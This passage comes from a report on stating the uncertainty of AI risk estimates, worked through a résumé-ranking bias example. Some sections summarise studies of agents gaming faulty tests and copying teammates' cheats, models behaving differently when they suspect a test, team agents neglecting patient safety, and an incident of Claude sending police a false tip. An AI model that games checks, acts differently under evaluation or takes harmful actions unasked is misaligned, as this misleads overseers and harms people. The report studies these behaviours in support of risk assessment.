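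Even so, they see value in rough estimates. Two risk models may produce very different estimates of the annual damage, but the same one of three safeguards may reduce it most in both. That may be enough for a developer that can afford only one safeguard to choose between them.

Cox's work shows that a crude estimate is not always better than none. A matrix that ranks risks backwards is worse than no matrix, because without one the developer would at least know that it was guessing. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, also argue that methods developed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism, because terrorists, unlike mechanical parts, gather information and compare options before they choose. Similarly, if a developer rates one kind of misuse as unlikely and therefore does little to prevent it, attackers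 who discover this may turn to it, making the estimate wrong.

A crude estimate is therefore good enough for some decisions but not others. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of five can distinguish 2,000 lost interviews from 20, but not from 1,500. Jackson and colleagues accept lower bounds for deciding which risks to tackle first, but want cautious upper estimates for enforcing a limit. A developer could use Murray and colleagues' results to decide which of the nine kinds of cyberattack they cover to guard against first. But it could not add up the nine results and conclude that its model was safe to release, because they leave out so many other kinds of attack.

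## How to report the reliability of a risk estimate

A developer that reports an estimate of 2,000 lost interviews a year should also report how far off the estimate could be. Otherwise, an employer cannot tell which decisions the estimate can support. Answers to six questions, reported with the estimate, would cover most of what the employer needs. The examples are invented.

| What the form should ask for | Possible answer for résumé ranking |
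|---|---|
| A range | Between 1,000 and 4,000 lost interviews a year |
| Variation between cases | Little bias in most vacancies, but a few where hardly any older applicant gets through |
| Main assumptions | Five qualified older applicants per vacancy, and no recruiter checks the ranking |
| Strength of knowledge | Weak, because nobody has studied how employers use the rankings |
| A sensitivity test | The total reaches 3,000 if the chance of losing an interview is 3 percent instead of 2 |
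| Conditions under which the estimate no longer holds | An employer lets the model send rejections itself |

There is no agreed format for these answers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among its unsolved problems how developers can present usable estimates that still show the uncertainty and the different ways harm could occur.

### What hiring studies leave out

Wilson and colleagues checked how often studies of bias in hiring tools report uncertainty. They used an existing survey of 22 studies, which contained 28 sets of results. Of these, 21 gave a single number with no measure of variability, four gave the variability for every result, and three gave it only for some. In a first look through the studies, they found none that formally described its knowledge uncertainty. To report variability, they prefer a graph of the whole distribution because it shows the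 average, range and shape at once.

They also found that only one of the 21 measures was a probability. It describes how well a program could work out a trait such as an applicant's gender from data that does not mention it, with 0.5 meaning no better than a guess. The other 20 measure the size of an unfairness. The lack of probabilities seems less serious than the missing variability, because a researcher can turn any measure of size into a probability by counting how often it crosses a threshold, as Wilson and colleagues do in their own analysis.

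The survey covers academic papers, some from as early as 2018, so it is not direct evidence of what developers write on forms. But developers who take their tests from these papers may well also adopt the habit of reporting a single number.

### How the spread changes the chance of harm

In Wilson and colleagues' illustration, more variability makes a harmful result more likely when the average selection ratio is 0.85 and less likely when it is 0.75, because 0.85 is above the 0.8 threshold and 0.75 is below it.

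If the results follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of spread), the chance of a ratio below 0.8 is

P(ratio < 0.8) = Φ((0.8 − μ) ÷ σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. As σ grows, the number in the brackets shrinks towards zero, and the chance moves towards 50 percent. It therefore rises if it started below 50 percent and falls if it started above. The next table uses invented spreads and ignores the fact that a real ratio cannot exceed 1.

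| Average ratio | Standard deviation | Chance of a ratio below 0.8 | Chance of a ratio below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 16% | Almost zero |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 69% | 7% |

The share of rankings below the legal threshold of 0.8 falls from 84 to 69 percent, but the last column shows that extremely unfair rankings become about fifty times as common, so the fall is not an improvement for applicants. A developer that reports only the share below 0.8 could present the more erratic model as the fairer one.

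### One set of rankings, two answers

Wilson and colleagues applied their advice to Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 résumé experiment. They compared white men's résumés with Black men's for one model, GritLM. For each job description, they selected the 50 highest-ranked candidates and divided the lower of the two groups' selection rates by the higher.

The average ratio was 0.763, below the threshold of 0.8. Individual ratios ranged from 0.042, equivalent to a split of 2 and 48, to a perfect 1. The distribution had a long tail toward low, unfair ratios, so Wilson and colleagues thought a standard deviation would describe it badly. They instead counted the hiring scenarios with a ratio below 0.8, which made up 55.41 percent of the total.

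To see how much these figures depended on the particular sample, they used bootstrapping, drawing new samples from their own results 5,000 times and recalculating the figures each time. The 95 percent confidence interval was 0.759 to 0.768 for the average and 54.11 to 56.70 percent for the share of harmful scenarios. An employer who saw only these intervals might think the developer knew the risk almost exactly.

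They then changed the threshold to 20 ÷ 30, or 0.666. They calculated that when an employer selects 50 people from two groups, a split of 20 and 30 is the smallest difference that is statistically significant on a standard test. Only 20.72 percent of the scenarios fell below the new threshold, with an interval of 19.67 to 21.75 percent.

The model's rankings were the same in both calculations. Each interval was less than three percentage points wide, but the two results were almost 35 points apart. Wilson and colleagues suggest reporting the chance of harm as between 19.67 and 56.70 percent. More tests of the same kind would narrow each interval but leave this range almost unchanged.

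The wide range is less misleading than either narrow one, but a form should also explain where its ends come from. An employer whose lawyers apply the 0.8 rule needs the 55 percent figure, and for that employer "20 to 57 percent" understates the problem. The 0.666 threshold is also flawed because it relies on statistical significance, which depends on how many people the employer selects. A larger employer would therefore get a stricter threshold for the same unfairness.

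Even this range covers only one of the choices Wilson and colleagues had to make. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, counted more than 70 measures of fairness. They also noted that New York City's law on AI in hiring required an outside audit for bias but set no threshold for passing it. The selection ratio is also the same whichever group does worse, so the 55 percent includes any rankings that put white men at a disadvantage. Wilson and colleagues accept that no assessor could test every combination of measure and threshold. A developer can at least test the two or three definitions its customers are most likely to use.

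### Giving a range when data are scarce

The hiring experiment produced about nine million data points, but many developers will have almost none for the harm they need to estimate. People who assess more familiar hazards also lack data. In *Identifying content to improve risk assessment communications within the Risk Profile*, assessors who fill in a standard form on hazards such as detergents told interviewers that they often could not give a probability. Some of their assessments rested on only a few accidents. They wanted the form to include more about the evidence behind each rating.

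A developer in this position can ask experts for a range. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* sets out the steps: define the quantity precisely, choose suitable experts, review the evidence with them, question them in a way that counters overconfidence, and write down their reasons. The written reasons are particularly useful to an employer, who can't check the judgement itself but can use them to see whether it came from somebody who has watched recruiters work.

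A probability range from experts expresses their beliefs, not a measured frequency. Wilson and colleagues suggest comparing it with familiar events. For example, someone who puts the chance of a false answer between 25 and 50 percent thinks it is at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and no more likely than heads in one toss.

### Assumptions and strength of knowledge

Two developers can report the same range based on very different evidence. *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis* (Flage and Aven, 2009) proposes a way to describe that evidence. In one example, an analyst assesses the risk of an explosion on an offshore gas platform. The analyst uses a crude model of how leaking gas spreads to estimate the chance that it ignites, and assumes an average number of workers nearby. The result may look precise, but the death toll could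 be very different because the gas could spread differently and the number of workers varies a great deal from hour to hour.

Flage and Aven therefore want analysts to list such assumptions next to the probability. In the résumé case, "five qualified older applicants per vacancy" is also such an assumption, since some vacancies will attract none and others fifty. Berner and Flage (2016), in *Strengthening quantitative risk assessments by systematic treatment of uncertain assumptions*, also point out that poor models, missing data and simplistic assumptions can hide uncertainty behind a risk figure.

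Flage and Aven also gave criteria for judging the evidence as a whole. Their levels were minor, moderate and significant uncertainty, which risk scientists now usually call strong, moderate and weak knowledge.

| | Strong knowledge: all of these hold | Weak knowledge: at least one of these holds |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | People understand the process well, and models predict it accurately enough | People understand it poorly, or models are missing or predict badly |
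| Data | Plentiful and reliable | Missing or unreliable |
| Assumptions | Very reasonable | Strong simplifications |
| Experts | Broadly agree | Do not agree |

Moderate knowledge is between strong and weak, for example when people understand a process well but have only simple models of it. Wilson and colleagues' appendix, which lists the criteria, labels the weakest level "Strong", evidently by mistake.

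Wilson and colleagues rated the knowledge behind their résumé analysis as weak, despite its nine million data points, because they had assumed a good deal about which models employers use, how much résumés differ and what happens when no person reviews the ranking. They add that a weak rating does not mean a bad assessment. A developer that uses sound methods on scarce data, and discloses the scarcity, may produce a better assessment than one with plenty of data and undisclosed assumptions.

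The rating is strict because a single failing is enough to make it weak. Experts disagree about something in almost every assessment of a general-purpose model, so nearly all assessments would be rated weak, and an employer could not use the rating to compare two developers. A form would be more useful if it asked for the four answers separately. An employer could then see whether to consult a lawyer, because the data is reliable but experts disagree about the threshold, or to run a test, because there is no data on scanned résumés.

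Rating the strength of the knowledge behind an estimate matters most when the estimated probability is low. If a developer reports a tiny chance of a mass-casualty attack but rates its knowledge as weak, a regulator should not set the risk aside. *Out of sight but still in mind* makes this point about any event with very serious consequences whose low estimated probability is based on little knowledge. *Towards more transparent risk assessment of communicable diseases* describes a similar practice in public health, where experts grade their evidence as good, satisfactory or unsatisfactory and consider the grade when they describe how certain their conclusions are.

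### Testing how much the answer depends on each assumption

A sensitivity test shows how the estimate changes when the developer changes an input. Flage and Aven grade sensitivity by how much the input must change to alter the conclusion. Sensitivity is significant if a relatively small change is enough, moderate if it takes a relatively large one, and minor if it takes an unrealistically large one.

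They also describe a backwards version, in which the analyst starts from the conclusion and asks what would overturn it. Suppose the developer will accept at most 3,000 lost interviews a year. Its estimate of 2,000 assumes 400 employers, 50 vacancies each, five qualified older applicants per vacancy and a 2 percent chance that each applicant loses an interview. The total reaches 3,000 if the chance is 3 percent, or if 600 employers use the model. It also reaches 3,000 if all four figures are only about 11 percent higher, so a developer that varies one figure at a time will think its conclusion is safer than it is.

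A risk estimate can depend strongly on a figure that is known precisely. The developer may know from its contracts exactly how many employers use the model, so more research on that number would add little. The 2 percent may come from one small test, in which case a second test would be worth the money. Flage and Aven judge both how uncertain an assumption is and how much it affects the result, and give most attention to assumptions that rank high on both.

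Sometimes no single assumption explains most of the uncertainty. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the cyberattack study described earlier, SaferAI's researchers measured how far the distribution of total harm shifted when they fixed one factor, such as the number of attackers. All four factors contributed to the spread to a similar degree. A developer with that result should not promise that one more study will resolve the uncertainty. In nearly all of the nine scenarios, the spread also grew as the AI became more capable, which is a reason not to copy the width of an old model's range onto a new model's form.

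A developer should also test whether its results carry over to other settings. NIST's *Measure*, part of its AI risk playbook, recommends this for all measurements, though NIST is now revising the underlying framework. For résumé ranking, the developer could repeat its test with scanned résumés, another language and a different job market, then report the worst result as well as the average.

### The AI Risk Report Card

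Wilson and colleagues designed the AI Risk Report Card, a one-page summary for readers who will not work through all this. It has six parts: the activity, the possible consequence, its severity, the random uncertainty, the knowledge uncertainty and an overall risk level. The parts on severity and uncertainty each have a short verdict followed by a few plain sentences. The card for the résumé case includes the fairness measure's scale, from zero (the greatest harm) to one (no harm), which makes an average of 0.76 much easier to interpret.

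The card rates the harm as moderate and the knowledge uncertainty as high, and combines them into "very high risk". Raising the rating for uncertainty has merit, because it prevents a developer from getting a reassuring rating for a model it has hardly tested. But the card's rating does not follow from the criteria that Wilson and colleagues reproduce in their appendix. Those criteria reserve "very high" for risks with the potential for extreme consequences, and they give moderate consequences with weak knowledge as an example of moderate risk. One could defend the higher rating by citing the worst rankings, which have ratios near 0.04, but the reason given on the card is "moderate harm and high uncertainty".

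The card's entry for random uncertainty could also mislead an employer. It reads "minimal variability", which is true only of the average across thousands of rankings. Individual rankings ranged from almost total exclusion to perfect balance, and an employer with one vacancy does not get the average. The card also gives the chance of harm as 54.11 to 56.70 percent, leaving out the 20.72 percent result and mentioning only in general terms that experts disagree about what counts as harm. A developer that adopts the card should report the wider range that includes this result and describe the spread of individual rankings separately from the precision of the average.

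Wilson and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether the card is useful. An obvious first experiment would be to give the card to people who buy recruitment software and see whether they choose better than people who get only the average.

### Safety margins and expiry conditions

A developer needs more than a range to decide whether to release its model, and a safety margin can help. The margin is a gap that the developer leaves between its estimate and the most harm it will accept, in case the estimate is too low. If the limit is 3,000 lost interviews, a model with an estimate of 2,000 passes. But if the developer thinks the true figure could be twice as high, it should compare 4,000 with the limit, and the model fails. If recruiters caught half of the unfair rankings, the doubled figure would fall to 2,000, and the model would pass with the margin included.

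Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to include a safety margin when deciding whether a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect society on a large scale, is acceptable. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its capabilities, or that people get around the safeguards. Developers must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. For example, if a company's last three estimates each turned out to be half the true figure, a margin of 10 percent would be hard to justify.

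The Code requires a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" but doesn't specify how large it should be. It also lets developers express an estimate in words, such as "moderate", which makes it unclear how to apply a margin. Developers can partly solve this problem by using the measurable levels of risk they have to define, mainly in terms of what a model can do. For example, if experts think a model becomes dangerous once it solves 80 percent of a set of hacking tasks, a cautious developer could require stronger safeguards at 60 percent.

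The Code allows a developer to treat a new model as similarly safe to an older one if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. This comparison also requires a "sufficiently wide" margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what the developer knows about the older model.

Developers choose their own acceptance criteria, so a generous limit can cancel out a careful margin. They can avoid suspicion of this by setting the limit and the margin before they see the test results, and by reporting the estimate, the margin and the limit as separate figures.

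The developer should also state what would make the estimate out of date. The Code calls for the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for accepting a risk would no longer hold, and a form for an ordinary model could include the same question. The backwards sensitivity test identifies some of these conditions. If 600 employers would bring the total up to the limit, the developer can state that it will redo the estimate at 500. Other conditions depend on what customers do, such as training the model further on their own records or using it in an untested language. The developer should say who will notice each change, because it can count its customers but may never hear that an employer has stopped checking the rankings.

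### Whether readers understand ranges

People often misread ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment in which people read that a chemical in drinking water would most likely cause cancer in 1 person in a million, but that the true risk could be anywhere from zero to 10 in a million. About half took the highest number as the correct one. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that when people saw a range with no further explanation, some thought every value in it was equally likely, others thought the middle was more likely, and a few thought the ends were.

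People also interpret ranges in ways that suit them. In the two studies reported in *Seeing what you want to see*, participants' motives and worldviews affected which values they thought likely, even after the researchers controlled for numerical skill. A salesperson at the recruitment software firm may focus on 20 percent, while a lawyer for rejected applicants may focus on 57 percent.

Training does not stop people from misreading confidence intervals. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, doctors and statistics teachers. Many treated a confidence interval as the range in which the true value probably lies, or as a forecast of future results. A 95 percent interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in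 95 percent of repeated samples if the sampling is unbiased. The wording on Wilson and colleagues' card, that harm will occur 54.11 to 56.70 percent of the time "in most samples", comes close to treating the interval as a forecast.

According to the food safety guidance, fewer people misjudged a range when it came with a best estimate and a confidence level, and a graph weakened the influence of people's motives. In the résumé case, the developer also has to label the ends of the range, because each end belongs to a different definition of harm. The label could read, for instance, "21 percent if harm means a ratio below 0.666, 55 percent if it means a ratio below 0.8". Without it, a reader who assumes that the middle is most likely will settle on about 38 percent, which is not the result under either definition.

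Developers may also worry that buyers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested this early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Everyone read that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10 to 34 percent, and others read that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. The range made people trust the number slightly less but did not affect their trust in its source, while the vague sentence could lower trust in both the number and the source. Procurement staff reading a developer's form may react differently from members of the public reading about a virus, but the result gives developers little reason to replace a range with "some uncertainty remains".

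### Whether wide ranges excuse inaction

A company that dislikes a safeguard can cite the wide range of a risk estimate as a reason to wait for better evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that calls for stronger evidence helped delay rules on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. Waiting can also be sensible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt useless or harmful policies if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait.

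Experiments on climate cooperation partly support this worry. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarises games in which players pay into a common effort to avoid crossing a threshold beyond which everyone suffers heavy losses. Groups that know where the threshold is usually do not cross it. When they are uncertain where it is, cooperation collapses, although players still contribute more than they do with no threshold. These are laboratory games, and players are uncertain about where the danger begins rather than about the size of a risk estimate. Still, the results suggest that it is worth stating an exact limit on a form even when the estimate beside it is rough.

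Even a wide range is often enough to make a decision once an organization has set a limit on the harm it will tolerate. If the rates in the résumé case held for an employer with 50 vacancies a year, between 10 and 28 of its rankings would be discriminatory. An employer that will tolerate no more than five has to act whether the number is 10 or 28, so further research would not change its decision. An employer that will tolerate 40 can go ahead. Only an employer whose limit is between 10 and 28 has a reason to narrow the range first, and it can have recruiters check the rankings in the meantime.

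Without the range, the employer could not make this comparison, and a company tempted to delay could dispute a single number just as easily. The more practical danger is that a developer will protect itself with a range so wide that no result could prove it wrong. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* explains that readers find narrow ranges more informative, while wide ranges are more likely to contain the true value but can seem evasive. A reviewer who reads "between 0 and 100 percent" should ask the developer which values its tests have ruled out.

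## What makes a model's effects harder to predict

Sometimes a developer can only give a wide range because the model or its use makes the effects hard to predict. A new version may have abilities that the old one lacked, customers may retrain the model, or the model may act where nobody is watching. NVIDIA's scoring formula reduces all this to one predictability rating, so an employer can't tell from the rating what is unpredictable or why. A form can instead include a separate question about each cause.

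These causes can shift an estimate or widen its range. Suppose a developer expects 2,000 lost interviews a year, with a range of 1,000 to 4,000. If employers let the model send rejections without a recruiter's check, nobody corrects its errors, and the developer may have to raise the estimate to 4,000. If software firms retrain the model on their own records, some will reduce the bias and others will increase it. The best estimate might stay at 2,000 while the range widens to between 500 and 8,000. As with multiplied errors, the wider range can raise the average even though the best estimate hasn't changed.

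The table lists eight predictability-reducing factors, their usual effect and a question that a form could ask about each.

| Factor | Usual effect on the estimate | Question for the form |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities that appear with scale or better tools | Raises expected harm and widens the range | What can this version do that the last one could not, and which tools did it have in the tests? |
| Learning or modification after release | Mainly widens the range | Who can change the model, and which changes lead to new tests? |
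| Public weights | Raises expected harm and widens the range | Can people download the model, and what does it do without its safeguards? |
| Unplanned uses | Raises expected harm and widens the range | Which uses has the developer seen or heard of but not tested? |
| Acting without supervision | Raises expected harm and widens the range | What can the model do before a person looks, and can anyone undo it? |
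| Many agents interacting | Widens the range, and often raises expected harm | Did the developer test the model in teams like those its customers will run? |
| Behaviour that differs under test | Only widens the range, mostly upwards | How did the developer check that the model behaves the same way outside tests? |
| Rapid change in the setting of use | Only widens the range | Which changes among users or affected people would make the tests out of date? |

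The list omits growth in the number of customers. More customers raise the expected harm, but a developer that knows its sales figures can account for this without becoming less certain of its estimate.

### Abilities that arrive with a new version

When a developer updates its form for a new model, the old answers are a poor starting point if an ability has appeared suddenly. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes tests in which AI models tried to break into a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. The institute had expected its test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

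The jump looks smaller on other tests. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. On one set of attack scenarios, average success rose from 27 to 59 percent. On another set, average success on hard challenges rose from 17 to 39 percent, and neither model solved any challenges in the top category. These are large improvements, but someone who had seen the older model's 27 percent success rate would not have concluded that it was harmless.

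One likely reason for the difference is that a test with a single pass mark doesn't show partial progress. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step 90 percent of the time succeeds in about 4 percent of attacks (0.9³⁰). At 99 percent per step, it succeeds in 74 percent. A developer that reported only whole attacks would see a sudden jump from almost no successes, but would have had some warning if it had also reported the steps.

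Results also depend on the test conditions and the tools the model has. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news article, points out that the simulated network had no security team, that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, and that a setup error gave it a head start. In the résumé case, the developer may have tested the model without web access, and the software firm may later add a search tool. The model could then look up an applicant's age or religion, even though nobody has changed the model.

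### Changes, downloads and unplanned uses

A model's capabilities can change while its name stays the same. The news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* compares two checkpoints (saved versions) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on one of the AI Security Institute's easier simulations. The older checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the newer checkpoint would come out at least that far ahead nearly one time in five even if the two were equally capable. But it also solved a second simulation, which no earlier model had done, so the improvement was probably real. If a form gives only the model's name, an employer can't tell which checkpoint it is buying.

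Retraining can make a model safer or more dangerous, so this factor mainly widens the range. The same is true of a product that keeps learning. The bias may shrink if the product learns from recruiters' corrections to unfair rankings. But if it learns from which profiles recruiters open, and they mostly open the top five, it will learn to repeat its own rankings.

When a model's weights (its parameters) are public, anyone may download them, and the developer can no longer limit or monitor how people use the model. The AI Security Institute warns that its results, obtained with safeguards off, do not describe the models as the public can use them. For a downloadable model, however, results without safeguards are more relevant than results with them, because a user can retrain the model or remove the software around it. The developer also cannot withdraw a faulty version. Making the weights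 public therefore increases both the expected harm and the uncertainty about it.

Unplanned uses make a model's effects harder to predict because they produce inputs that the tests did not contain. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to answer a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably miss such a prompt, but ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred of them. If landlords start to rank tenants with the recruitment product, prompts about rent arrears and previous evictions may go from absent to common within a month.

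Barrett and colleagues recommend looking for risks in large models both before and after training, since training can produce abilities nobody planned. They also concede that finding dangerous abilities in advanced models may be difficult or even impossible. An employer should therefore assume that a developer's list of uses includes only those the developer thought of, and ask when the developer last added to it.

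### Acting without supervision

When a model acts without supervision, its errors take effect before anyone can correct them, which raises the expected harm. Its effects also become harder to predict because they depend on what it encounters on other people's websites and computers.

There is little evidence from real incidents. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news digest, summarises a report in which Anthropic described unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use. Claude gave police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications through a US government website. Anthropic responded by disconnecting its internal tests from the live internet.

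The summary does not give the number of tasks Claude had carried out, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. It does show that a model can surprise its developer on the developer's own premises, and that a test can do harm if the model has access to the outside world.

In the résumé case, the useful details are the actions the model can take and how long each one can be reversed. An employer can correct a draft ranking at any time. It can apologise for a rejection letter, but the applicant may already have accepted another job. If the model can also report suspected false qualifications to a professional body, the employer may never fully undo the damage from a mistaken report.

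### Models that work in teams

Software firms increasingly divide work among several AI agents, models that use tools and act with little human direction. One agent might read résumés, another check dates and a third rank the applicants. Two experiments from November 2026 suggest that testing each agent alone can be badly misleading about how the team will behave.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) covers 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

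Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94 percent did when they could read a shared record in which a teammate's cheat appeared as accepted. When the record contained only honest work, 4 percent cheated. A risk assessment form that gave the 7 percent figure would understate the rate in teams with an accepted cheat on record by a factor of 13.

Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents copy because the word "accepted" may act as permission and because the record contains working code that gets past the test. A rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the code.

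Some of the effect came from one sentence in the instructions. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, even though they had no teammate to copy. Without that sentence, and with an empty record, 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated. In a recruitment product, the software firm, not the model's developer, would write such instructions.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of all agents cheating after those rounds was 12 percent instead of 30.

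The results varied greatly with the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid also cites a study in which another Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, the opposite of Vaid's result. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so an employer cannot use the 94 percent figure to predict how often agents would take shortcuts with résumés.

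Memory also affected how often agents cheated. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39 percent. A firm could apparently limit the spread of cheating by starting new conversations, at least in this kind of work.

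In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied a different failure, in which no agent breaks a rule but none takes responsibility for the overall result. They asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but the data made it impossible to do both. The safety score was the share of cases caught.

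In some runs, a single agent did the work, while in others a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, divided it among themselves. On the first task, the team running on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a safety score 59 percentage points below the single agent's. On the second task, building a program that recommends news without spreading misinformation, the same model's team scored only 3 points lower, the smallest gap of any model. The other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points on that task.

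A developer could not have predicted the 59 points from tests of a single agent or of a team on the news task. The gap also did not shrink steadily in more capable models, so a developer cannot count on the next version to close it.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' records to find out what went wrong. In teams, agents less often tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients or tried to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker on the news task. Psychologists have long observed this in groups of people and call it diffusion of responsibility.

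Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and have the manager document the safety requirements. The experiments covered only Claude models and deliberately forced a choice between safety and cost, so the gaps may be smaller where these goals do not conflict. Even so, a software firm that sells a team of agents could reasonably be required to state which agent checks the final ranking.

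### Behaviour under test and changes in the setting

Models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, acknowledge this about the company's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. A typical bias test would be easy to recognise, because it contains dozens of résumés that are identical except for the names. If the model ranks them fairly because it recognises the test, the risk estimate will be too low. This factor affects how far an employer can trust the test, but not how much harm applicants suffer.

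Williams and colleagues reduced the problem by testing new models on real conversations. The models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in ordinary use, and much less often than in traditional tests. This is encouraging, though a model could presumably recognise a test without showing it.

Even a sound test becomes less relevant as the world changes. If most applicants start writing their résumés with AI, the wording will become more similar, and the model may give more weight to the names of schools and employers. That could help some groups and harm others, so the developer has reason to widen the range of its risk estimate but not to move the centre.

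Williams and colleagues found signs of such drift in ChatGPT. The rates of various kinds of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than when OpenAI replaced it with the next. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions during those periods, so users did not necessarily cause the variation. Whatever the cause, an employer may find that a rate measured in the first week does not hold in the tenth.

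The number of people exposed can also grow faster than expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI predictions. Most forecasters had expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent. If harm grows in proportion to use, a developer that relied on the forecast would have underestimated total harm by about 30 percent, even with a perfect estimate of the harm per task.

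### Five patterns of hidden risk

A model can pass every test of its individual outputs and still cause serious harm. Barrett and colleagues list five patterns in which this can happen: accumulated, accrued, correlated, latent and compounding risk. They credit the patterns to Mallah and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. One harm can fit several patterns.

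**Accumulated risk** comes from small harms that add up. One lost interview is a minor setback, but someone who loses one every month will have a longer gap in employment, which may lower their next ranking and make them more likely to lose another. A test that ranks each résumé once cannot detect this. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking which effects would appear or grow if people used the system for a long time.

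**Accrued risk** comes from a severe event that is unlikely in any one year but becomes likely over several. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance each year that the recruitment product leaks applicants' medical details. The chance of at least one leak in n years is

1 − (1 − 0.03)ⁿ

A harm with a 3 percent chance of occurring each year has a 14 percent chance of occurring at least once in five years and a 26 percent chance in ten. In the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, where a likelihood score of 1 means below 5 percent and 3 means between 20 and 50 percent, this risk would score 1 for a single year and 3 for a decade. A form therefore needs to state the period as well as the probability. If the yearly chance grew by half each year because more employers connected their databases, the five-year figure would be 34 percent.

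The formula assumes that each year's risk is independent of what happened in earlier years, which is reasonable if leaks come from unrelated accidents. It would be wrong if the 3 percent were the probability that the software contains one particular flaw that would cause a leak within months. In that case, a product with no leak in its first year would probably be safe from that flaw, and the five-year risk would stay close to 3 percent. The developer should therefore say whether the 3 percent reflects random or knowledge uncertainty.

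**Correlated risk** arises when many decisions go wrong together. Suppose a qualified woman applies to 40 employers, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting her. On average, four will wrongly reject her. If 40 recruiters judge her separately, there is practically no chance that all of them will reject her. But if all 40 employers rely on one model that always judges her the same way, she has a 10 percent chance of being rejected by every one.

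The expected number of wrong rejections is four in both cases, so the correlation alone only widens the range of outcomes. But 40 rejections can end a career, which is much worse than ten times the harm of four, so the shared model also increases the expected harm. Accuracy tests would not show the difference, because the model is right 90 percent of the time in either case.

**Latent risk** is absent or negligible at release and appears when people use a model in new ways, when its inputs change or when larger models gain new abilities. For example, most of Vaid's agents followed the rules until they saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. In the résumé case, a model might treat applicants fairly until employers start feeding it transcripts of video interviews, produced by software that makes more mistakes with some accents.

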